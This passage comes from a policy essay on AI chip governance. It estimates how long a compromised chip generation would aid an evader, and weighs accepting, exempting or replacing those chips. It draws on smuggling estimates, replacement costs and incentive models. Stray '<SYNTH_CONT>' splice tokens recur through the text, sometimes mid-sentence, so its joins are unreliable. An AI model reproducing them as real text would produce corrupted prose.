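| 2 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 6,250 | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 33,000 | 11,000 | 1,200 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 50 | 2,000 | 40 | 1 | 0.6 years | 1.8 years |

At the central estimate, 10,000 ungoverned chips are too few for this evader to train the model in the first year. For the next two years, the evader can train it only with those chips. After three years, the evader could train it without them, so the compromise no longer matters for this particular danger, and the regime has failed for a different reason. Barnett similarly argues that computing limits in general become useless if a dangerous model needs only a single consumer GPU.

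The compromise does its harm during a window whose length depends on how many times more chips it gives the evader. Here it gives a hundred times as many, an advantage that two years of tenfold annual progress would cancel out. Slower algorithmic progress makes the window start later and last longer. If *p* is 2, the ungoverned chips make no difference for more than three years and then matter for nearly seven. Broken chips hardly affect these dates. If a quarter of the 10,000 had failed, the evader would wait about six weeks longer at the central rate.

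### How much of the progress an evader could use

*p* is one of the most uncertain numbers in this subject. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, taken from a 2024 study. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compared recent models on a common index and found a weighted average of about 60, although the median was nearer 16. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked directly for newer models that matched an older one with less training. It found that the training needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of around 10, but it describes this method as quite unreliable.

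These estimates rest on few models. Developers often do not publish how much computing power they used, and a model can score well on a test without being equally good at practical work. The Epoch essay calls the evidence shoddy but argues that a severalfold fall each year is still likely, because different methods support it. Its range of 2 to 50 seems a fair summary. An authority planning for a dangerous capability should give more weight to the upper half, because underestimating the rate would do much more harm than overestimating it.

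An evader with a small cluster may benefit less than the headline rate implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example cited in the Epoch essay, the transformer, a modern design for language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a run of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. When the paper extrapolated to runs of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, efficiency grew by an average factor of only 2.23 a year, and two changes accounted for most of the growth between 2017 and 2023. If this pattern holds, the requirement will fall more slowly as it approaches the size of cluster that an evader could hide. But the experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so these estimates depend on extrapolating to runs 100,000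 times larger.

Much of the measured progress may also come from better data, some of it produced by stronger models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities using about 3% of the computing power. An evader can use distillation to copy a capability that an existing model has, but it helps much less in reaching one that no model has. Estimates based on catching up will therefore overstate how quickly an evader could be first to reach a new capability.

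The evader must also know the better methods. Anyone can use published research, but leading companies keep many of their techniques secret. Barnett argues that a regime meant to last more than a few months would have to restrict some AI research as well as chips, because algorithmic progress erodes limits on computing power. But there is also a danger that AI systems will start doing the research, since they could improve algorithms just by running, which takes far fewer chips than training them did.

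Epoch's unit of capacity compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which leaves out memory and the connections between chips, both weak points of older designs. DumpsterCluster shows that software can partly compensate. Its engineers gave each GPU at most a few layers of the model and passed only the results from one GPU to the next, which required just 3.125 gigabytes per second between chips. This worked for running a finished model, but training one also requires the chips to exchange large numbers of corrections, so the cluster's success is weak evidence that second-hand V100s could train anything near the frontier.

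### Which measure fits which goal

The affected share is the natural measure for a regime that aims to keep a lead over a rival, as American export controls do. If both sides learn of new methods at about the same time, algorithmic progress helps them equally and does not change their relative position. A rival confined to ungoverned chips falls behind because its stock stays fixed while the leader's grows. The gap most directly affects the use of AI, because each side's stock of chips limits how many copies of a model it can run, and therefore how much work its AI systems can do for companies, laboratories or armed forces.

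Even when the affected share is small, the lead in capability can be short. Suppose the two sides start level, have the same algorithms, and put computing power into their best models in proportion to their chip stocks. After four years of growth at 2.5 times a year, the leader has 39 times as much computing power as the rival. But with *p* at 10, the leader's effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows 25-fold every year, so a 39-fold gap is only about 14 months of progress. With *p* at 3, it would be 22 months. An authority could therefore see the affected share fall below 3% and still face a rival little more than a year behind. The lead would be longer if the leader kept its algorithms secret or the rival started with fewer chips.

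The ungoverned share of chips is a misleading measure for a regime that has to keep a dangerous capability out of reach. Sales of governed chips lower that share without reducing the number of ungoverned chips, and the number an evader needs keeps falling as algorithms improve. The authority should instead estimate how many affected chips someone could gather unnoticed and how soon that many would be enough. It can also estimate when that person could have achieved the same capability without them. On the central estimate of algorithmic progress, the gathered chips may be enough after one year and unnecessary after three. The most dangerous period would then come well before the old chips leave commercial service.

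These dates apply to preventing a dangerous model from being trained. If one already exists and has leaked, an ungoverned generation matters until its chips physically fail, because running a model takes so few of them. Barnett notes that the files for the largest openly available models total about one terabyte. DumpsterCluster's 128 GPUs have two terabytes of memory, so a $22,000 cluster of eight-year-old chips could in principle hold such a model, though it might run it very slowly.

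Some capabilities fall between the two cases because the danger depends on how well others can defend themselves. A model that can find flaws in software is less threatening once defenders have used a better model to find and repair the same flaws. If the leader uses its advantage for that kind of defence, an old capability becomes safer over time, and the shrinking share is again informative. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is harder to offset this way because vaccines and protective equipment take years to reach everyone who needs them.

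## Accepting an ungoverned generation

An ungoverned generation loses most of its share of the world's computing power within a few years, so the cheapest response to a compromised root key is to accept it. This means the authority lets owners keep running the chips and does not try to replace them or introduce checks as strong as the ones it has lost. Acceptance can take three forms, which differ in how much the authority still knows about the chips and what owners may do with them.

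### Doing nothing, exempting, or waiting

An authority that does nothing leaves its rules unchanged. Honest owners keep applying for licences, and nobody pursues those who don't. This costs almost nothing, but to accept the loss rather than ignore it, officials must stop relying on the chips' reports when they make decisions.

Regulators could also exempt the chips from licensing but keep them on a register. In return for the exemption, owners would declare each chip's identity number, its location and any sale. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, suggests combining a central registry with location checks. After a compromise, those checks could give false results, so the register would depend on paperwork and physical audits. Smuggled chips would not be on the register, but any unlisted chip found would be suspicious.

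The authority can also wait for the chips to age while tightening controls on resale, export and cloud access. The United States recently adopted such controls for other reasons. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American buyers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain these licences. The controls apply to sellers and data center operators and do not depend on a chip's signature,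 so they would work equally well on an ungoverned generation.

Regulators already allow some installed chips to stay in use. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies even outside China. But the guidance did not require genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the rules to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains.

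### The case for acceptance

The argument for acceptance has four premises:

1. The affected chips make up a shrinking part of the world's computing power.
2. Firms within reach of the law hold most of them.
3. Large numbers of other chips are already ungoverned, so these add little.
4. Newly made chips can carry a new key, so the loss does not spread.

If all four are true, replacing or inspecting the chips would probably cost more than the harm it prevented.

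The ungoverned chips' shrinking share is a good reason to accept them if the regime aims only to preserve a lead. If it has to stop a particular model from being trained, the number of ungoverned chips matters instead, and accepting them leaves a dangerous period before better algorithms make them unnecessary for training that model.

A manufacturer that has not discovered the theft has no reason to switch to a new key, and the thief may still have access to wherever the manufacturer keeps the next one. The manufacturer can limit the damage by changing keys with every batch, whether or not it suspects a theft. But a new key restrains only people who buy new chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites reports that Beijing has made some purchases of foreign chips conditional on buying Chinese ones in a ratio of 70 to 30. A buyer trying to become self-sufficient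 may keep its ungoverned chips and buy no more.

The other two premises depend on who has the world's accelerators.

### Who owns the chips, and where they are

About 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These estimates come mainly from customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that trade data can show where advanced AI chips go because nearly all of them are packaged in Taiwan, where the finished silicon gets its casing and connections. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip is little more than half as powerful as the world average. An earlier count of AI supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found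 75% of total performance in the United States and 15% in China.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates ownership separately. It infers chip sales largely from the makers' revenue, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

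An American regulator can therefore reach the owners of most of the world's capacity by dealing with five companies, all of which have a great deal to lose. But these figures cover all accelerators, and a compromise affects only the chips that trust one key. Google's own TPUs, which would not carry Nvidia's key, amount to almost 4 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Excluding them reduces the five companies' share to about 64%. An authority would need the same figures for the affected generation alone.

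A chip's user may also not be its owner. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company, so a violator could be a customer of a respectable owner. But cloud providers already meter their customers for billing and can cut them off, as Tang and Tran point out, so a rented chip remains under some control even when its licence check has failed. Customers could evade this control by spreading a job across many small rentals. Some members of the working group that Tang and Tran consulted estimated that if a job could be split across ten clusters, providers would have to investigate customers at a tenth of the size that worried them. Many more honest users would then come under scrutiny.

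A regulator can make little use of its legal powers without enough staff. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as so short of resources that suppressing smuggling has been almost impossible. Concentrated ownership helps, since agreements with a few large companies would cover most chips. But those agreements would do little about the remaining 29% of world capacity, which was nearly 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

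The premise is weakest in an agreement between states. American law can bind the American companies that own most accelerators, but that would not reassure China if it suspected the American government of breaking the agreement. Having chips concentrated in one country would make such a violation easier. China would need checks that it could carry out or verify itself.

### How many chips have already escaped control

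Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China, one based on chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain and the other on chips that reached users in China. The diversion estimate adds up allegations from indictments and press investigations, and comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of that. In one, prosecutors allege that employees of the American server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia could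 account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.

Epoch AI reduced the alleged total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then divided the result by the fraction of smuggling that is detected. Its median guess for that fraction was about 25%, informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends more on this guess than on any other. If 150,000 H100-equivalents are known to have arrived, a detection rate of 80% implies a total of about 190,000, and a rate of 10% implies 1.5 million.

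To estimate resale, Epoch AI followed an earlier model from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each one handles. It estimated that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each typically selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for chips that users import without a dealer.

| Method | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
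|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI combined the two by averaging random draws from each, which is why the last range is narrower than the others. The narrowing is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. Both methods depend on what journalists notice, and they share some cases, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk are broadly compatible with Epoch AI's but add little independent support, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model.

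Trade statistics provide a better cross-check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) find a similar gap in 2026. These statistics also include ordinary servers, but the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit suggests that many were AI systems. Nanos, Patel and Sherman put the value at a minimum of about $11 billion for 2026 alone, so the number of smuggled chips may have grown considerably since Epoch AI's estimate. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells supply-chain data and has not published all of its evidence.

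China therefore has hundreds of thousands of accelerators that American rules were supposed to keep out, besides those it bought legally or made itself. Every accelerator now in use is ungoverned in the sense that no operating-licence regime exists. Another 10,000 chips from a compromised generation would make little difference to a violator who can already draw on this stock.

This comparison will become less reassuring as a regime matures. If licensing begins in 2028 and somebody steals the key in 2032, the chips that predate the regime will by then be old and make up a small part of the world's capacity, while the compromised ones could include most of the best chips available. Chinese accelerators that never trusted the authority's key would probably add little ungoverned capacity by comparison. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026,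 and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

The existing stock of ungoverned chips is also unevenly spread. A company in a country with little smuggling may have none, and a compromised key could give it thousands. Governments also decided where to allow ungoverned chips knowing that they were ungoverned, but they may allow governed chips to go to buyers they would otherwise have refused.

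### Chips sold only because they were governable

Advocates of hardware-enabled governance often cite larger exports as a benefit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location verification, American officials must choose between broad restrictions, which push customers towards Chinese chips, and generous exports, which lead to massive diversion. It argues that verification would let American companies sell more chips. The same reasoning applies more strongly to operating licences, since a government might let a rival state buy a million accelerators if each one would stop working within days of losing its licence.

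The United States has already sold chips to China on non-technical conditions. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of exports of Nvidia's H200. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, an American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen its remote users. Tang and Tran report that some researchers estimate this would allow just under a million H200s, and warn that the conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China. An operating licence would in principle solve that problem, since the seller could enforce its terms from abroad.

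If the key is then compromised, the buyer still has the chips, but the seller has lost the control over them that made the sale acceptable. Accepting that loss makes the sale unconditional, which the seller had judged too dangerous. The seller is worse off than if the governance regime had never existed, because without it the seller would not have sold the chips.

A million H100-equivalents was about 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but it would have increased China's capacity by more than half. Epoch AI's figures imply that China then had about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own production, or roughly 1.9 million with the median estimate for smuggling. The 71% share held by the five large American companies is irrelevant here because the chips that matter are the ones they do not own.

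A seller should therefore allow for the risk of compromise before the sale. Let *b* be the benefit of selling a chip, *g* the expected harm if it stays governed, *u* the harm if it does not, and *p* the probability of a compromise while the chip is useful. The sale is worthwhile if

*b* > (1 − *p*)*g* + *pu*

or, when *u* is greater than *g*,

*p* < (*b* − *g*) / (*u* − *g*)

If *b* is 3, *g* is 1 and *u* is 11, the seller should go ahead only if *p* is below 20%. But *p* will probably rise as sales grow, because each additional chip makes the key more valuable to the buyer, and a rival state may have an intelligence service capable of stealing it. If the seller has made clear that it would accept a compromised key, the buyer has no reason to fear discovery.

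The best argument for acceptance here is that the seller may have no alternative. It cannot seize the chips, and the buyer may not have been the thief. The seller can still stop selling new chips and let its own stock outgrow the buyer's. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* models how far restrictions could widen the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and that available to Chinese firms. With strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and an end to H200 licences, the American advantage in 2027 doubles from 6 times to 12. By 2030 it could be anywhere from 5 to 17 times, depending mainly on how fast China expands its own production.

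Those results favor waiting with tighter controls over doing nothing, at least if the seller aims to stay ahead. They are much less helpful if the aim was to prevent the buyer from training a particular dangerous model, for which a million chips would be ample. In that case the seller needs a remedy agreed with the buyer before delivery, such as a right to inspect the chips if the key is compromised, because the buyer has little reason to grant one after the compromise.

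### Resale to less watched owners

Chips first sold to reputable owners may not stay with them. Suppose an ungoverned generation contains 5 million chips, owners retire a fifth of them in a year, and 2% of the retired chips reach buyers who hide them. Those buyers would gain 20,000 chips, enough for some frontier training runs, while official figures would still show almost the entire generation with reputable owners.

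The trade in new chips shows how easily this could happen. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it, as a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology explained to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

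Exemption makes this problem worse because a chip that needs no licence is worth more to a buyer who would be refused one. It may be the only kind that buyer can use, whereas an honest buyer gains only slight convenience. Epoch AI reports that smuggled hardware can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the least trustworthy buyers may well outbid the rest. An authority that exempts chips should therefore keep control of their sale by allowing transfers only to registered buyers and requiring proof of destruction when an owner scraps them.

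It should also impose these resale rules before it restricts cloud access. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants have been trying to sell their Nvidia chips since the November rule. Tang and Tran warned in February that restricting remote access could lead customers to seek hardware instead, including through smugglers. With an ungoverned generation, such sales would move chips from cloud companies that can still cut off a customer to owners whose chips nobody can disable.

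### Whether others would go on complying

Exemption would also put companies that buy newer accelerators at a disadvantage, because they would still have to apply for licences while competitors with older ones would not. They might reasonably object, or buy up exempt chips themselves. Acceptance relies on the old chips becoming less important over time, and exemption would slow that decline by giving owners a reason to keep them longer.

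States have more at stake. Rhodium Group associates Anthropic and supporters of strict export controls with the argument that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows too. Other governments could say the same of their own rivals. If an exemption left one party with a million chips outside the licence system and another with almost none, the second party would have good reason to doubt that the limits still applied to both.

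The authority can reduce this resentment by exempting chips from the licence check but not from the limits that the check enforced. If an agreement caps the computing power that each party may use for training, every registered chip could count against its owner's cap as though it were training a model all day. Owners would then gain nothing from the exemption except less paperwork, and would have a reason to scrap chips they no longer needed. The other parties would need access to the register and a way to test its accuracy. The rule would still not cover undeclared chips.

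## Replacing the compromised chips

An authority that cannot accept leaving a generation of chips ungoverned can try to exchange them for chips with an uncompromised root key. No other response restores the licence check itself, but replacement works only for chips that their holders turn in.

In a voluntary trade-in, owners can exchange an old chip for a new one, a discount or cash. Under compulsory replacement, the law sets a date after which nobody may run an old chip. Partial replacement changes only the part of the machine that holds the key, and would be by far the cheapest of the three if it worked.

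### Changing only the security chip

According to the H100 product brief that Petrie quotes, a separate device called the CEC checks the accelerator's firmware. If the fused key were only in the CEC, a technician could replace the CEC and keep the expensive accelerator. But it is unclear from the quoted description whether the accelerator also checks signatures against its own key.

If the accelerator does not authenticate the CEC, it will start whenever the CEC gives permission. A new CEC would reject the thief's firmware, but an owner who wanted to run that firmware could put the old CEC back or wire in a component that always gives permission.

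If the accelerator has its own fused key, replacing the CEC leaves that key in place, and the accelerator still accepts signatures made with the stolen key. The new CEC then adds a second check, much as an update with a second key would. An owner can undo an update by rewriting memory, but removing the new CEC's check requires soldering on every board. Reworking 10,000 boards is slow and leaves marks an inspector could find.

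Replacing the security chip would be more useful in future designs if the accelerator started only after receiving a signed answer from an approved security chip. The accelerator would then need its own fused key to recognise approved chips. Someone could steal the private half of that key too, but it would be easier to guard because the manufacturer would need it only when making or replacing security chips and could otherwise keep it offline. An update cannot add this requirement to existing accelerators, because the thief's firmware would leave it out.

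For chips already sold, a new CEC would mainly help honest owners who fear hostile firmware. The authority has to replace the accelerator to restore enforcement.

Keeping the rest of the server would still save money. Epoch AI cites one estimate that a complete H100 server sells for about 38% more than its eight GPUs, so other parts make up a little over a quarter of the price. The share is larger in newer systems. In *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, 卜 reports the research firm Bernstein's estimate that a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, Nvidia's latest, costs about $9.1 million. The GPUs account for $3.96 million and their high-bandwidth memory for another $1.09 million, which leaves about 45% for everything else.

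These savings depend on the manufacturer still making an accelerator that fits the old server. Most GPUs from Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, come in systems that pair every two GPUs with one Nvidia CPU, so the smallest practical replacement may be a whole board. The manufacturer also cannot easily reuse the old chip's memory, which is the most expensive component of an AI chip according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, because it is bonded into the same package as the compromised silicon.

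### The cost of replacing a million chips

The cost of replacing *N* chips is

*C* = *N*(*P* − *R* + *I* + *L*)

where *P* is the price of a new chip, *R* the remaining value of the old one, *I* the cost of installation and *L* the value of the work lost during the exchange.

The table applies this to a million one-year-old B200s, a Blackwell design, and a million three-year-old H100s. The new prices are rounded from the illustrative figures on *The market behind AI hardware*, the website of Stoa, a GPU marketplace. The chips' remaining values are based on the assumption that a chip loses a fifth of the current price of a new one each year. The installation cost is a guess. Lost work is thirty days' rent, at $5.61 an hour for a B200 and $2.35 an hour for an H100, the H100's rate in March.

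| | One-year-old B200 | Three-year-old H100 |
|---|---|---|
| New price, *P* | $44,000 | $26,000 |
| Remaining value, *R* | $35,000 | $10,000 |
| Installation, *I* | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Lost work, *L* | $4,000 | $1,700 |
| Cost of a million, by the formula | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| Cost of a million if the old chips are scrapped | $50 billion | $30 billion |

The last row is more realistic. In an ordinary trade-in, the dealer recovers the old product's remaining value by reselling it, but reselling ungoverned chips would return them to the market that the programme is trying to remove them from. The manufacturer could recover some of the value by running the old chips in a data center open to inspectors, but *R* is zero if it scraps them.

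The formula is also unreliable during a shortage. 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026), a machine-written article on a Chinese financial site, cites figures from the data firm Silicon Data showing year-old B200s reselling at 158% of their original list price. If a used chip sells for as much as a new one, *P* and *R* cancel out and the formula gives only $6 billion. But used chips are that expensive because buyers cannot get enough new ones, so a replacement programme could not buy a million new chips at the listed price.

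Lost work costs owners little only if the exchange is quick. An owner whose B200 sits idle for a year loses about $49,000 in rent, more than the price of a new one. An authority should therefore let owners run the old chips until the replacements are on site, even though this prolongs the period without enforcement.

Owners need to replace the compromised chips' computing power, which takes fewer units if the new chips are faster. By Bernstein's figures, a Rubin rack does 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a Blackwell rack, so about 286,000 Rubin GPUs could replace a million B200s. At $9.1 million a rack, they would cost about $36 billion, including servers and networking. A B200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 by the same measure, so replacing a million H100s would take only about 114,000 Rubins and cost $14 billion. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21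 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026) reports that other analysts put a Rubin rack at $6 million to $9 million. At $6 million, the totals fall to $24 billion and just under $10 billion.

However, replacements that only match the old chips' arithmetic speed would leave owners with less memory. A million H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 80 million gigabytes in total, while Bernstein's figures imply about 33 million for the 114,000 Rubins. An owner who runs large models on old chips might reasonably refuse that exchange. Prices are also rising. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, reported that the largest customers had been told to expect increases above 15% in many cases for systems shipping from early 2027, because of memory costs.

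The manufacturer's costs are much lower than its prices. Epoch AI estimated that a B200 cost Nvidia about $6,400 to produce, so a million would have cost $6.4 billion before memory became so expensive. Companies that design chips for themselves also pay less. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the price of a seventh-generation TPU to Google at about $12,000 and the cost of a Trainium2 to Amazon at about $4,000. But while demand exceeds supply, the manufacturer could have sold each chip it provides as a replacement, so Nvidia would give up close to the full price.

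### How much output replacement would absorb

If a manufacturer makes *Q* chips a quarter and sets aside a fraction *f* of them for replacements, the programme takes

months = 3*N* / (*fQ*)

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia does not publish unit sales, but it reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending on 25 October 2026. If about 82% of that came from computing hardware, as in recent years, and the average price was about $45,000, Nvidia sold around 2 million GPUs that quarter.

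| Manufacturer | Chips per quarter | Months to replace a million, using all output | Using a quarter | Using a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2 million | 1.5 | 6 | 15 |
| Broadcom (TPUs) | 800,000 | 3.75 | 15 | 37.5 |

No manufacturer would halt its sales, so the last two columns are more realistic. Growth in output would shorten the longer programmes. TPU shipments, for example, rose by about 65% in a single quarter. But a generation may contain far more than a million chips. If a quarter of current output went to replacements, replacing 5 million Nvidia GPUs would take two and a half years. On the central estimate of algorithmic progress, the most dangerous period runs from about one to three years after the compromise, so much of the replacement would come too late.

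Supplying fewer, faster chips would not avoid the bottleneck. Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). At about $70,000 for each GPU with its memory, Nvidia sold at most about 286,000 GPUs in those systems. Matching the arithmetic performance of a million B200s would have taken all of these GPUs.

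Spending more would not quickly increase the supply of replacement chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks three inputs that can limit output: advanced logic wafers, the packaging that joins logic to memory, and high-bandwidth memory. Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Three companies make most of it, and Stanciuc reported in August that their output still lagged behind demand. Bernstein expects the price of memory in Rubin GPUs to rise from about $16.60 a gigabyte to about $53 in 2027. That increase would add about $10 billion to the cost of a million Rubins. A large replacement order would push the price up further, including for buyers whose chips were never compromised.

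There is no large stockpile of replacement chips. Nvidia's inventory amounts to about a third of a quarter's sales, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), and inventories normally include parts and unfinished products. Epoch AI assumes that a finished chip is sold 12 weeks after its logic wafer is used and 8 weeks after its packaging and memory are used. If keys are fused, chips already in production can still receive a new key, but if the key is in the masks, replacements cannot arrive until at least three months after new masks are ready.

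### Who could pay

Nvidia could afford to replace a million of its chips. It earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to October, more than the $50 billion cost in the table, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. There is a good case for charging the manufacturer if it held the key, because the prospect of the bill would encourage it to guard the key properly. But it would also encourage the manufacturer to deny a theft, which is another reason not to leave the announcement to the manufacturer alone. Charging the manufacturer would be hard to justify if a mathematical weakness broke a signature scheme that everyone had considered sound. The bill might also bankrupt a smaller chipmaker, leaving the compromised chips unreplaced.

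Owners would be exchanging used chips for new ones with more years of use left, so they could fairly pay something for the extra years. Charging them the full price would penalise those who had followed the rules and give the rest another reason to keep their old chips. Many operators have also borrowed against their hardware. Cape Fear Advisors reports that credit agreements at the cloud companies CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale exclude GPU servers from the equipment the companies may dispose of in the ordinary course of business, so they would need their lenders' consent before joining a trade-in.

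The state has the strongest reason to pay for replacements when the danger is to the public or to national security rather than to the chips' owner. It can also pay to replace chips whose manufacturer has gone bankrupt. But a manufacturer that expects taxpayers to cover the cost of a key theft may spend less on preventing one.

Private insurers are poorly suited to this risk because a stolen root key affects every chip in the generation at once, whereas car insurers can rely on drivers not all crashing on the same day. Cyber insurers worldwide collect roughly $15 billion a year in premiums, less than a third of the cost of scrapping and replacing a million B200s. Their policies also often exclude attacks by states, and a state is the most likely thief.

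A levy on every chip sold could build a replacement fund. If the chance of a compromise during a chip's useful life were 5% and replacement cost $50,000, the expected cost would be $2,500 a chip. But if all the chips relied on the same key, they would all need replacing at once, and a $2,500 levy would pay for only one in twenty. Using separate keys for separate batches would make the fund much more practical. With ten equal batches, a levy of $5,000 a chip would pay to replace one whole batch, which would be enough unless the thief had taken several keys from the same vault.

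I think a fund should pay first, the manufacturer should cover a fixed further amount, and the state should cover anything beyond that. The manufacturer would still have a reason to protect the key, and replacement could begin before a court decided who was to blame.

### Making owners take part

Petrie suggested several ways to get existing owners to install licensing firmware, which would also work for a trade-in. A government could require compliance by regulation or make it a condition of easy approval for future chip purchases. The manufacturer could withdraw the warranty from anyone who refused. Losing easy approval and the warranty would not matter to an owner who plans to buy no more chips and can do without repairs.

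American export law governs what people send abroad and what happens to it there, so it would not oblige a company in Virginia to give up chips that it bought legally and runs in its own building. Congress would have to pass a law to require that. If the law let the government take the chips, the Constitution would require just compensation, which at the values in the table is about $35 billion for a million one-year-old B200s. A ban on using the chips without a valid licence check might cost the government less, because courts are less ready to order compensation when a law restricts the use of property than when officials take it, though owners would certainly sue for compensation.

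The United States claims control over American chips wherever they go. It can deny a foreign company more chips, or parts and repairs for those it has, but it cannot remove the chips itself. The host government has to do that under its own law, either by choice or because an international agreement requires it. A seller can strengthen its position by leasing chips instead of selling them, because it would still own them, but local courts would have to enforce the lease.

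Export rules could even make it harder to replace compromised chips in China. According to Epoch AI, an exporter of H200s to China has to show that the sale will not reduce manufacturing capacity for American customers. During a shortage, replacement chips would fail that test, so regulators would have to make an exception.

### Which owners would hand in their chips

A trade-in attracts the owners who lose least by giving up their compromised chips, a problem economists call adverse selection. A cloud company that wants to keep its export permissions gains nothing from an ungoverned chip and will accept a new one, but a company training a forbidden model will keep its old chips.

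Suppose an owner is offered *S* for each chip. The chip's ordinary remaining value is *R*, and freedom from the rules is worth a further *m* to this owner. Anyone who keeps a chip faces a penalty *F* if caught, which happens with probability *q*. The owner will hand the chip in if

*S* + *qF* > *R* + *m*

For an honest owner *m* is zero, so any offer above *R* is enough. An evader's *m* may be large. Smuggled hardware can sell for twice the manufacturer's price, which suggests that freedom from the rules can be worth as much as the chip. If *R* and *m* are both $35,000, the authority would have to offer more than $70,000. Because it cannot tell who the evaders are, it would have to offer everyone the same amount, which would raise the cost of buying back a million chips from $35 billion to $70 billion.

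A penalty is cheaper than a higher offer because honest owners never pay it. How large it must be depends on how well the authority can find hidden chips. If the authority offers $35,000 a chip, the penalty has to exceed $350,000 a chip when it catches one evader in ten, but only $70,000 when it catches half. No realistic penalty or price would persuade a government that wanted the chips for a secret military programme.

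A new chip is worth little to an owner who would be refused a licence to run it, so only a cash offer could attract a smuggler's customer. Prices in China give an idea of how much cash that might take. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. If each held the usual eight chips, that is about $10,000 a chip, compared with $1,900 for a second-hand A100 elsewhere in March.

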